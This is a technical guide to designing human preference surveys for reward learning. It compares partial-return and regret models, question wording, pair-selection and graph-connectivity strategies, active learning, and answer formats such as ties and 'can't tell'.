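Regret still predicted the answers better than partial return did. Knox and colleagues measured the average cross-entropy loss on answers that they had not used to set the scale of the rewards. Guessing 50% for every pair gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. The last two losses correspond to giving the observed answer a typical probability of about 54% and 57%, so even regret leaves much of what people did in this task unexplained.

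A more direct test grouped pairs of clips by the difference in their partial returns. If people looked only at partial return, the values of the first and last states would not affect their preferences within a group. In the two groups large enough to test, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

The regret model also produced a good agent from fewer preferences. When Knox and colleagues split the data into sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more preferences per set, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although driving was usually slightly better with regret.

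Regret is harder to compute than partial return, which only requires adding up rewards. The values in the regret formula depend on the reward function, which is still unknown while the model is learning. Knox and colleagues approximated these values by preparing a collection of policies in advance and recording how much of each reward ingredient, such as coins or brick squares, an agent following each policy would encounter on average. They could then estimate the values for any candidate reward function by seeing which of these policies scored best. This shortcut only works if the reward is a weighted sum of known ingredients, which is a strong requirement for a new task.

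### Why partial return can miss the right reward

Even if people did judge by partial return, their answers might not contain enough information to find the right reward function. The most serious gap is that comparisons of equally long clips can't show whether 0, 2 or −10 should be added to the reward for every step, because any such constant cancels out.

A constant error in the reward at every step is harmless in tasks with a fixed number of steps, such as Bewley and Lecue's, because every possible episode gains or loses the same amount. In the delivery task, it can change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination on ordinary road. The trip earns 50 for the last move and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of 41. Wandering around for 100 moves loses 100. If the learned reward is too high by 2 at every step, the trip is worth 61 and the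 wandering is worth 100. The agent learns never to deliver anything, although its reward function matches the correct one on every pair of three-step clips.

Pairs in which one clip ends early can solve this problem, because the constant then no longer cancels. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of such comparisons only to help the partial return model, which without them produced driving worse than moving at random. The warning about clips of unequal length therefore has an exception when episodes can end early, since a survey that relies on partial return then needs some clips that show early endings, both in success and in failure. The constant is not a problem under regret, because a change that makes wandering earn more reward than delivery also changes which decisions count as mistakes.

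Another gap appears if people never make mistakes. For example, a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability gains 0.5 on average, so it is better than a safe action worth 0. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose 0.5 on average and the safe action would be better. In both cases, a person who always chooses the higher partial return would rank winning above safety and safety above losing, so their answers would not show whether the gamble is worth taking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes provide the missing information, because people pick the worse clip more often when the two returns are closer together. Someone who judged by regret would reveal the answer without making any mistakes, because they would prefer both outcomes of the gamble to safety when the prize is 11, and safety to both outcomes when it is 9.

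Single-step clips also give no information about how heavily the agent should discount later rewards, because their partial return is a single reward, which is the same whatever the discount.

Knox and colleagues proved that regret has none of these gaps. With unlimited answers about every possible pair, a reward function fitted with regret always has the same best policies as the true one. The proof assumes that people judge by regret, and no survey comes close to covering every pair.

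### Can organisers change how people judge?

If people don't judge in the way a reward model assumes, researchers can change the model or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used the delivery task again and taught everyone its rewards, so the aim was to change how participants used the rewards, not what they valued.

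In the first experiment, two of the three groups saw figures next to the clips. One group saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score". Another saw each clip's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the best possible score before and after the van's moves. Nobody told participants to use these figures. The control group saw only the clips. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" A real survey can't include these figures, because calculating them requires the reward function that the survey is supposed to find.

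The second experiment trained people to work out the figures. Participants calculated them for example clips, then practised on pairs with feedback. They also learned what to ignore. The partial return group, for instance, was taught not to choose a van merely because it looked likely to score more later. In the survey, this group had to say which path had the highest "score so far", and the regret group which had the highest "biggest possible final score". The results therefore reflect both the training and the new question.

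The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, the question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, it was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In one of two follow-ups, people trained on the delivery task then judged a different task. In the other, the van could enter tunnels that took it to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return were no longer equivalent. The question for change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

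The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the target quantity. An answer matches if someone following that quantity without error would have given it.

| What changed | Target | People (changed / control) | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
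| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question only, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question only, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

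Training people and showing them figures on screen both had significant effects for both targets, partial return and regret. Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return, raising agreement by about ten percentage points. In the first four experiments in the table, the control group's answers matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues. This also left less room to raise agreement with regret.

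The p-values probably make the smaller experiments look more certain than they are, because the tests treated each answer as independent although nine or ten people gave up to 50 answers each. Comprehension checks removed 33 of the 60 participants in the question experiment, so its results describe people who understood the task unusually well.

The test with a new task is the most relevant to real surveys, where organisers can train people on a task with known rewards but need their judgement on a task whose rewards are unknown. The new task involved a spaceship on its way to Earth, with different rewards and hazards. Training people to judge by partial return carried over well to this task, but training them to judge by regret made no detectable difference (p = 0.94).

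Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that people found it too tiring to calculate regret and learn a second task. People in the regret group found it harder to focus than those in the partial return group and were less confident that they could work out the figure. However, they rated this difficulty only 2.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, which doesn't suggest exhaustion. The control group already matched regret 73% of the time, so training may not have been able to raise that rate much. People also agreed more with the regret rule, at 6.6 out of 7 compared with 4.8 for partial return, even though they found it harder to apply.

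Closer agreement with a preference model did not always produce a better agent. After training in partial return, people followed it much more closely, but rewards learned from their answers did worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the clips, which mostly showed random moves, included too few pairs in which one van reached its destination early. When they added 50 such pairs with synthetic labels, the results improved.

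Regret training did not make people's answers on the spaceship task match regret any more closely, yet the rewards learned from those answers produced near-optimal agents more often. With ten people per group, it is hard to tell whether this is a real benefit or chance.

### What participants expect the agent to do next

Regret and change in expected return both assume that the agent will make perfect decisions after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues doubted that people make this assumption, especially about an agent that is still learning. They proposed a model in which participants imagine a policy $\pi$ for the agent, based on what they believe it can do. The score of a clip, leaving out discounting, is then

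$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi}(s_t)\right]$$

where $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ are the totals the agent can expect if it continues with policy $\pi$ instead of the best one. If the participant imagines a perfect agent, the score is the regret with its sign reversed.

In the brick wall example, suppose a participant thinks the car would usually fail to escape, and so values its first state at −60 instead of −5. Escaping with a scrape then scores −5 + 0 + 60 = 55. The score is positive because the car did better than the participant expected, whereas with regret the best possible score is zero.

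Dandekar and colleagues give another example, in which one car takes a short road along a cliff edge and another takes a long road well away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If participants prefer it because they overestimate the agent, the trained agent may take it too and fall off.

They tested this with synthetic labels on a small grid with cliffs. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the simulated judge assumed a rate of random moves that could be right or wrong. When the agent never moved at random, labels from a judge who knew this led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for a judge who expected random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the average return was −7.4 for a judge with the correct belief and −8.5 for one who expected no random moves. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, a judge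 who expected no random moves did better than one who knew the true rate (3.1 against 1.5).

The evidence that real people's beliefs matter comes from the driving study, where a video of a crash made participants favour caution more than a video of a safe drive did. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. For one person drawn at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other is.

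A crash could also make people more cautious by reminding them that driving is dangerous, without changing their view of this particular car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked both groups which skills the car should learn, and used the language model GPT-4 to rate how safe the replies made the car sound. The ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who have just watched a car crash will naturally mention crashing when asked how the car should improve.

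The wording of the task may strengthen the effect. Dandekar and colleagues told all participants that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, because they wanted people to think about how the car would behave in future and not just rate the clips. Many preference surveys explain their purpose similarly. Organisers who want people to judge only what is on the screen may do better to omit the purpose or add that the agent's later behaviour doesn't matter.

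### When people prefer the lower return

The human study in *Residual Reward Models* suggests that people can ignore a clip's total reward even when it is on the screen. Five volunteers watched pairs of animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip's total reward appeared above it as a guide for close cases, and volunteers were asked to avoid ties. The researchers published an example with differing totals and reported that in such comparisons most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total. The clip with the higher total could look clumsy or indirect.

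They did not report how often this happened across the 400 comparisons, so their result shows only that return and human judgement can differ, not why. The volunteers may have been judging the quality of the robot's decisions, as in the regret model, or they may have cared about graceful movement, which the benchmark's reward leaves out. Changing from partial return to regret would help only in the first case. In the second, the survey would be working as intended, because the labels would reveal a goal missing from the benchmark.

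In the delivery task, by contrast, showing a score brought people's answers much closer to partial return. Those participants had learned that the score measured the van's profit and that profit was the aim, while the window volunteers had only a number for reference. A displayed number probably influences people more if they believe it measures what they are supposed to care about.

### What to ask

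The wording of the question should match the quantity the reward model adds up. For partial return, which most reward models use, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is the best-supported choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also shortlisted a more explicit version, "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?", but did not test it. The instructions can also tell participants not to guess what would happen next, as Christiano and colleagues told their contractors. A practice pair like the two cars near the wall would test whether participants had understood, because the required answer feels wrong.

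For collecting preferences based on regret, "Which path do you prefer?" appears to work as well as "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording is still useful in tasks that involve luck, if the instructions explain that a good decision can turn out badly. In the experiment with tunnels, the question alone had no benefit. Participants also need to know the rules and the agent's limits well enough to recognise a good decision.

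No tested wording has reliably led people to judge clips by change in expected return. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret instead. It is also ambiguous, because it could mean choosing a path to follow first or choosing a starting position. A more literal question would be "Counting what it gained or lost on the way, which agent improved its position more?" Nobody seems to have tested this question, so organisers should try it on a few people first.

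Showing complete episodes makes the wording less important, but the problem remains if the starting conditions differ. In Bewley and Lecue's RoboCar task, where the goal moved between episodes, a car that drove perfectly towards a distant goal could still have a lower return than a mediocre driver with a nearby goal. Many people would make allowances for the harder start, which would be correct if they were judging regret. Bewley and Lecue's reward model relied on differences in return, so a survey of this kind should either tell participants not to make allowances or pair clips with the same starting position and goal.

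## Which pairs should each participant receive?

Two hundred clips make 19,900 possible pairs, and each participant in Bewley and Lecue's survey rated ten pairs per task. The simplest way to choose those ten is at random. Suppose a program instead showed the clips in the order the pilot agent produced them, so that the organisers' colleagues, answering on Monday, saw beginner behaviour and their friends, answering on Friday, saw skilled behaviour. If colleagues cared most about saving fuel and friends about soft landings, the survey would rank beginner behaviour mainly by fuel use and skilled behaviour mainly by how softly the agent landed.

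Assigning pairs to participants at random prevents differences between people from systematically favouring particular clips, though those differences still add noise to the scores. Randomising the order within a session prevents fatigue from always affecting the same clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised both the order of the pairs and the order of the two clips within each pair.

A participant can still get a poor selection by chance. If 10% of the clips show a successful landing, a participant who sees 20 clips has a 12% probability of seeing no success at all, so this would happen to seven or eight people out of 62. Organisers can prevent this by sorting the clips into groups, such as early, middle and late training, and drawing at random from each group.

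### Why the comparisons have to be connected

Bewley and Lecue's program drew pairs at random, but never paired a trajectory with itself or repeated a pair. After the first pair, it also always included one trajectory that already had a rating. This last rule keeps the *comparison graph* connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons leads from any rated trajectory to any other. Each point in the graph is a trajectory, and each line joins two trajectories that someone has compared.

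To see why this matters, take four trajectories, A, B, C and D. One participant's answer puts A one unit above B, and another's puts C one unit above D. Nobody has compared a trajectory from the first pair with one from the second. All three sets of scores below fit the answers perfectly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second solution | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
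| Third solution | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

D is far better than A in the second solution and far worse in the third. If a third participant rates B and C as equal, the scores have to be 1, 0, 0 and −1, apart from a constant that can be added to all four without changing any comparison.

Software may not warn the organisers that a graph is disconnected. A common version of least squares returns the solution with the smallest scores, so each separate group averages zero. If A and B came from a trained agent and C and D from a beginner, the two groups would wrongly get the same average score.

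Pairing RoboCar clips only if they have the same goal position, as the previous section suggested, would split the graph into one group per goal, with no common scale. Bewley and Lecue's method requires a connected graph because it gives each trajectory a score before fitting any rewards. A neural network that learns rewards directly from the comparisons, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, can link separate groups if similar states occur in them, but the link depends on how well the network generalises.

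### How far 620 labels go

Each label involves two trajectories, so 620 labels include 1,240 trajectory appearances. That averages 6.2 comparisons per trajectory for a set of 200, but only 1.24 for RoboCar's 1,000.

A connected graph also limits how many trajectories the labels can cover. The first comparison includes two trajectories and each later one adds at most one more, so 620 comparisons can connect at most 621. At least 379 RoboCar trajectories therefore had no rating.

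Without the third rule, the program would need more labels to connect everything by luck. For $n$ trajectories, a random graph becomes connected at around

$$\frac{n \ln n}{2}$$

comparisons. The logarithm comes from the last few trajectories, which random draws keep missing. With 200 trajectories the formula gives 530, and 620 random pairs would connect them all about two times in three. With 1,000 it gives 3,454, more than five times what the survey collected.

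| | Pendulum, LunarLander | FoodLava | RoboCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories in stock | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Average comparisons per trajectory | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.24 |
| Random pairs needed to connect all | 530 | 1,198 | 3,454 |
| Most that 620 connected pairs can reach | 200 | 400 | 621 |
| Expected reach under the survey's rules | about 190 | about 315 | about 460 |

The last row follows from the published rules. Each pair must include a trajectory that already has a rating, so it can add at most one new trajectory and often adds none. This guarantees that the rated trajectories are connected, but it reaches fewer trajectories than free random choice. Random choice would show participants about 710 of the 1,000 RoboCar clips, but the largest connected group would contain only about 360.

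The rule also favours trajectories that enter early, because they are eligible for the reserved place for longer. In RoboCar, each trajectory in the opening pair would take part in about eight comparisons on average, while the average for all rated trajectories is 2.7.

Even in a connected graph, two parts can be joined by a single comparison. A mistake in that answer shifts every score on one side relative to the other, and it can't be detected from the data. Connecting 460 trajectories takes 459 comparisons, which leaves about 160 of the 620 to check the others. Pendulum has about 430 spare comparisons for far fewer trajectories. Drawing 200 clips from RoboCar's 1,000 and using only those might have worked better, although participants would then have seen less varied behaviour.

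Researchers who study crowdsourced video quality have analysed this problem in more detail using *HodgeRank*, a method that also fits scores by least squares and separates contradictions within groups of three items from contradictions around longer loops. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (Xu, Yan and Yao, 2014) explains that random graphs suit online surveys because raters arrive unpredictably. Connecting all $n$ clips in a random graph requires a share of the possible pairs well above $(\ln n)/n$, while ruling out contradictions around long loops requires a share well above $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 200 clips, the second threshold is about 1,400 pairs.

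*Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (Osting, Xiong and colleagues, 2015) uses the *Fiedler value* to measure how well connected a comparison graph is. The value is zero for a disconnected graph, and the higher it is, the less a given amount of noise in the answers can disturb the scores. In large random graphs, it stays close to the number of comparisons that the least-compared item has received. This suggests that organisers can look for clips with only one or two comparisons and show those to the next participants.

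### Repeated pairs and the side of the screen

No two participants judged the same pair, so the survey could not measure how much participants agreed or distinguish a careless answer from an unusual preference. This matters when combining different people's answers.

The rule against repeats made very little difference. If the program had made 620 draws from the 19,900 pairs with repeats allowed, only about ten of the labels would have repeated an earlier pair. In RoboCar, the expected number of repeats is 0.4. Osting and colleagues also found, using the Fiedler value, that sampling with and without repeats performs about equally well when people have compared only a small share of the pairs, and that banning repeats helps only when the graph is dense.

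Two people will receive the same pair by chance too rarely to measure agreement, so organisers have to plan repeats. They could give 60 randomly chosen pairs to two people each, which would take 60 extra labels. If people chose the same clip in 80% of these pairs, the 95% margin of error would be about ten percentage points, which is rough but enough to distinguish good agreement from near-random answers. The video-quality data that Osting and colleagues used had far more repetition, with 209 people making 38,400 comparisons of 1,200 pairs, or 32 per pair.

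The published rules also put the clip that already had a rating on the left, so about 40% of RoboCar's rated clips would appear only on the right. Which clips entered late was random, so any preference participants had for the left side would add errors to the scores without systematically favouring good or bad behaviour. If the program chose promising clips more often, the clips on the left would tend to be better, and the same preference would favour good behaviour.

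Randomly swapping the two clips just before display solves this problem. The program records which clip it put on the left and, if it swapped them, converts a rating $r$ on the 0-to-10 scale to $10-r$ before saving the label. Random swaps also make the bias measurable. Without a side bias, the average rating before conversion should be close to 5. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3, an average over 620 answers has a standard error of 0.12, so a bias of half a point would be obvious.

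### Keeping track of pairs on a server

When several people answer at once, a server that checks only saved answers can give two of them the same pair. The server therefore needs to mark each pair as free, reserved or answered. It has to find a free pair and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that no other request can take the pair in between.

Some participants close the page after four of their ten pairs, so each reservation should expire, perhaps after an hour, and return the pair to the pool. If the first participant later comes back and answers it, the organisers can keep both answers, since an extra repeat is useful. They should reissue abandoned pairs rather than replace them with new ones, because people may give up on clips that are long or confusing, and replacements would leave those clips underrepresented.

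Drop-outs can also disconnect the graph. Suppose someone has compared A with B, and the server sends B and C to one participant. It then treats C as rated and sends C and D to a second participant. If the first participant leaves without answering, C and D have no link to A and B. The server can avoid this by counting a trajectory as rated only after saving an answer about it. Organisers can also check the graph each evening and send the next participants pairs that restore any missing links.

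An easier solution is to prepare the pairs in blocks. Osting and colleagues point out that random comparisons are easy to collect in parallel because each process can draw from a block assigned beforehand. For 200 clips, the organisers could generate 199 random pairs that connect all the clips, add one more pair, and divide the 200 pairs into 20 blocks of ten. The first 20 people to finish would connect all 200 clips, whereas the survey's rules would reach about 190. Later participants would receive random pairs, and the server would only have to reissue unfinished blocks.

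### Choosing informative pairs

Choosing pairs at random ignores earlier answers. Informed selection, or *active learning*, uses a provisional reward model to look for pairs whose answers would improve the model most.

Bewley and Lecue's version, which they used with synthetic labels, gives each trajectory an *upper confidence bound* equal to its estimated score plus two standard deviations. A trajectory with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 1.2, while one with an estimate of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6 gets 1.6. The program favours pairs whose bounds have a high sum. This directs labels to uncertain trajectories and to overrated ones, whose scores fall once people judge them. It also helps the reward model to distinguish good behaviour from excellent behaviour, so that the agent is still rewarded for improving.

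Christiano and colleagues chose pairs using disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on different samples of the same labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used three models to predict the answer to each, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, a person's answer will support some predictions and count against others. The answer would do little to distinguish between the models if all three predicted 50%.

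*Information gain* expresses this idea in bits. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* defines it as

$$H\big(\text{average prediction}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{each prediction}\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a prediction. In the first example, the average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of one bit. The separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.65, so the expected gain is 0.35 bits. In the second example the gain is zero. A simpler rule that looks for average predictions near 50% could not tell the two pairs apart.

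*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applies disagreement and information gain to a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which is close to the survey case. Its program can score many candidate pairs in parallel. It can also draw random candidates until a time limit and return the best one found, which avoids scoring all 499,500 RoboCar pairs.

### Is informed selection better than random choice?

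The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement is mixed. In a test with synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues found that it led to worse performance than random choice in some tasks. They called disagreement a crude approximation to the value of an answer. By contrast, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement throughout because it had reliably produced better agents than the other selection methods in an earlier benchmark.

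Studies of video quality are more favourable to adaptive selection. In *Hybrid-MST*, Li, Mantiuk and colleagues (2018) simulated comparisons of 60 items with 10% of the votes reversed. All four adaptive methods recovered the scores more accurately than a method based on random graphs. However, one full round of these simulations contained 1,770 comparisons, or 59 per item, compared with 6.2 per Pendulum clip. Osting and colleagues found that choosing each pair to raise the Fiedler value worked better than choosing pairs at random when comparisons were few. The advantage shrank as they raised the share of reversed answers from zero to 10% and then 30%, so careful selection may help less when participants are unreliable.

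Recent results from language models, where people or programs compare written responses, give reasons for caution. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that several earlier methods did worse than random choice. They found high-quality responses but paired them with each other, so the data had too few clear differences to learn from. Selecting pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked better. Bewley and Lecue's rule also favours pairs in which both trajectories look good, so it might have the same weakness, although nobody seems to have tested this with behaviour clips. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection by uncertainty with random choice at equal labelling budgets and found random choice hard to beat. Selection has less to improve in language models than in a new robotics task, because language models begin with extensive knowledge and already produce good candidates.

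A review from ecology, *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), lists conditions in which informed selection may do no better than random choice, or do worse. Two of these, starting with almost no data and selecting in large batches, fit online surveys well. A single random run is also a poor baseline, because the review reports that results from random sampling varied by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings.

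### Pairs that are easy to answer

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer gives the most information about the gap between two clips' scores when the clips are about equally good, but people also find these pairs the hardest to judge. A pair is no use if the participant can't answer it, so several methods select pairs with clear differences. *SENIOR* (2025) prioritises pairs with visibly different movement. *CLARIFY* learns from earlier answers how far apart two clips usually are when people can distinguish them, filters out many of the ambiguous pairs, and then picks the remaining ones with the most disagreement.

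Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAPPER* that two clips can look quite different and still be hard to rank because both are equally bad. Their system trains a second model on the pairs that people could not judge and uses it to avoid similar pairs. It also trains a new policy from scratch after each update, since successive versions of one policy tend to behave alike. A survey could similarly get more varied clips by recording several agents trained separately.

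*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) creates new trajectories instead of searching a fixed stock. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and the distance travelled on grass. It draws different sets of weights that fit the answers so far, plans the best trajectory for each, and shows the person the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search also changes the environment, for example by moving objects on a table or altering the surface of a road, to find a setting in which the different weights lead to clearly different behaviour.

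Twenty-five people tested CRED and two other methods, "random rollouts" and "mean belief", on two robot tasks: carrying coffee across a table and delivering food by road. They answered six questions per task with each method. Random rollouts picked the most informative pair from random trajectories in randomly varied environments. Mean belief followed the current best estimate of the reward, with some random exploration. The table gives medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one.

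| Measure | CRED | Random rollouts | Mean belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's improvements were statistically significant except its accuracy advantage over random rollouts in the table task. The study is evidence that a program can make questions both easier and more informative, but not that CRED beats random pairs, because even the "random rollouts" method chose its pairs by information gain. Participants also saw paths drawn as arrows on a picture, which are quicker to compare than videos, and the researchers had told them what to prefer.

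CRED chooses each question after the previous answer, so it doesn't fit a survey directly. Organisers who know the relevant features could still use its first step. Before the survey opens, they could draw many plausible sets of feature weights, train an agent for each set and record clips of the agents' behaviour. The clips would show behaviour that different people might want, without a pilot agent trained on the ground-truth reward.

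### Updating the choice in batches

Informed selection can choose pairs in batches instead of updating after every answer. Li and colleagues choose $n-1$ pairs at a time for $n$ items. They give each possible pair a weight equal to one divided by its information gain, then find the set of pairs that connects all the items with the lowest total weight, known as a *minimum spanning tree*. Every item appears at least once, and many people can work on the batch at the same time. For 100 items at 15 seconds per comparison, collecting 99 comparisons one after another takes about 25 minutes, while 99 people working on a batch simultaneously would need about 18 seconds.

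Li and colleagues switch to spanning-tree batches only after the number of answers has reached the number of possible pairs. Before that, choosing the single best pair each time generally worked better in their simulations. For 200 clips, the switch would come after 19,900 answers, 32 times as many as Bewley and Lecue collected per task. Li and colleagues' results therefore don't show that these batches would beat random pairs in a survey the size of Bewley and Lecue's.

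Updating the pairs during the survey is technically easier than Bewley and Lecue feared. Their survey received about 89 labels per task each day, so nightly updates would have been almost as frequent as those in their synthetic experiments, which came after every 60 labels. The organisers could run the fitting program each evening and upload a new list of pairs, without the website doing any learning.

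Batches bring back one of the problems that random assignment solves. If experts answer early in the week and beginners later, the two groups receive pairs chosen in different ways. Organisers can reduce this by making part of every batch random, say two of each participant's ten pairs. In a survey of 62 people, that would provide 124 random labels per task. If the organisers don't use these labels to fit the reward model or select pairs, they can test the model on a fair sample of the stock, which the selected pairs can't provide.

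## What answers should participants be able to give?

The options for answering after watching a pair of clips differ mainly in how much they record about how strongly a participant prefers one clip, or why they have no preference.

| Format | What it records | What it loses | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which clip is better | Strength, and whether the participant saw any difference | 1 bit |
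| Choice with "tie" | Also that the clips are about equal | Strength, and slight preferences that people call a tie | 1.6 bits |
| Choice with "tie" and "can't tell" | Also that the participant could not judge | Strength, and why the participant could not judge | 2 bits |
| Scale from 0 to 10 | Direction and strength | The reason for a 5 | 3.5 bits |
| Slider with 21 positions | Direction and strength in finer steps | The reason for a middle position | 4.4 bits |
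| Score for each clip | Whether a clip is good or bad in itself | Differences between clips with the same score | 1 bit for pass/fail, 3.3 for 1 to 10 |

The last column gives an upper limit. An answer only carries that much information if participants choose all the options equally often and make no errors, so a finer scale may add much less in practice.

### "Tie" and "can't tell"

A participant who has to choose between two equally good clips will pick one more or less at random, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But when only one person judges each pair, as in Bewley and Lecue's survey, a forced choice records that random pick as a definite preference. A tie instead records a preference probability of 0.5, the average that many random picks would give.

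People make more mistakes when the two clips are close in quality. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and chose the one that better achieved a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. Their answers matched the ground-truth reward less often when the difference in return between the clips was smaller.

If the survey offers ties, people may choose them to avoid effort. A tie hides a slight preference, such as that of someone who would pick the left clip 60% of the time.

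A participant who answers "tie" has compared the clips and found them about equal, whereas one who answers "can't tell" has given no information about which is better. Storing both as 0.5 distorts the scores. Suppose that clip A's return is 2 higher than clip B's, so people who can judge the pair prefer A with probability 0.88, but 30% of participants can't see what is happening. If the organisers store "can't tell" as 0.5, the average preference probability falls to 0.77, and the estimated difference shrinks from 2 to about 1.2. If they leave those answers out, the estimate stays at 2.

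Discarding "can't tell" answers is harmless only if the people who gave them would otherwise have answered like everyone else. Participants probably also give this answer more often for dark, fast or confusing clips, so discarding it would remove more comparisons of those clips. Organisers should therefore count the "can't tell" answers for each clip before discarding them.

A third reason for not choosing is that a participant may understand both clips perfectly and still be unable to rank them, for example because one car is faster and the other is safer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) call this incomparability in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. They point out that researchers usually discard such pairs together with those that people found unclear, although a conflict between goals is useful information.

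Their model gives each trajectory a separate return for each of $d$ objectives. If $\delta$ is the list of differences between two trajectories, the four possible answers get these scores:

$$\text{first better: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k \qquad \text{second better: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k$$

$$\text{tie: } \alpha \qquad \text{incomparable: } \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{std}(\delta)+\beta$$

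The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The standard deviation is large when the objectives disagree. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, if one car is 4 better on speed and 4 worse on safety than the other, people answer "incomparable" 98% of the time. If it is 4 better on both, people prefer it 94% of the time. If the cars are equal on both, "tie" is the most likely answer, at 48%.

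The model is harder to fit than Bradley–Terry. Drago and colleagues proved that no model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases can have a convex loss, so a fitting program may stop at a solution that is not the best. The model also produces a reward with several parts, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh speed against safety.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) used simulations to test the value of letting people report indecision. Learning was faster when the simulated person could report it and the learner used these reports. Forced choices did better only when indecision was most severe, and that result relied on the unlikely assumption that completely undecided people still choose with well-behaved, unbiased noise.

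On Bewley and Lecue's scale, 5 meant no preference. But 5 was also the best option for participants who were torn between speed and safety or had not understood the video, so the organisers can't distinguish them from participants who found the clips equal. A "can't tell" button beside the scale would have separated at least those who had not understood the video.

### Evidence on ties from video generation

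Until recently there was little human data on ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) noted that instructions to annotators usually ruled them out, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also lacked human-labelled ties. Developers of video generators have since collected many of these labels. Their annotators also judge short clips, but for visual quality and natural movement rather than for an agent's decisions.

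For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos. The annotators chose "A wins", "ties" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched its text description. Asking about each aspect separately avoids much of the conflict that makes pairs incomparable, but participants must give three answers per pair instead of one.

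To use the ties, Liu and colleagues adopted an extension of Bradley–Terry with a threshold $\theta$ greater than 1:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{G_i}}{e^{G_i}+\theta e^{G_j}}$$

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the probability that either $i$ or $j$ wins. With $\theta = 5$, two clips with equal returns tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17% of the time. If the returns differ by 2, the better clip wins 60% of the time and ties 38%. If they differ by 4, it wins 92% of the time.

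They compared this model with plain Bradley–Terry and with a model trained on scores from 1 to 5 that the same annotators had given each video. The table shows the percentage of new pairs on which each reward model matched human judgement.

| Reward model | Visual quality, all pairs | Visual quality, ties left out | Motion, all pairs | Motion, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 47.4 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
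| Trained on scores | 54.2 | 73.6 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Bradley–Terry | 52.3 | 77.1 | 59.4 | 73.5 |
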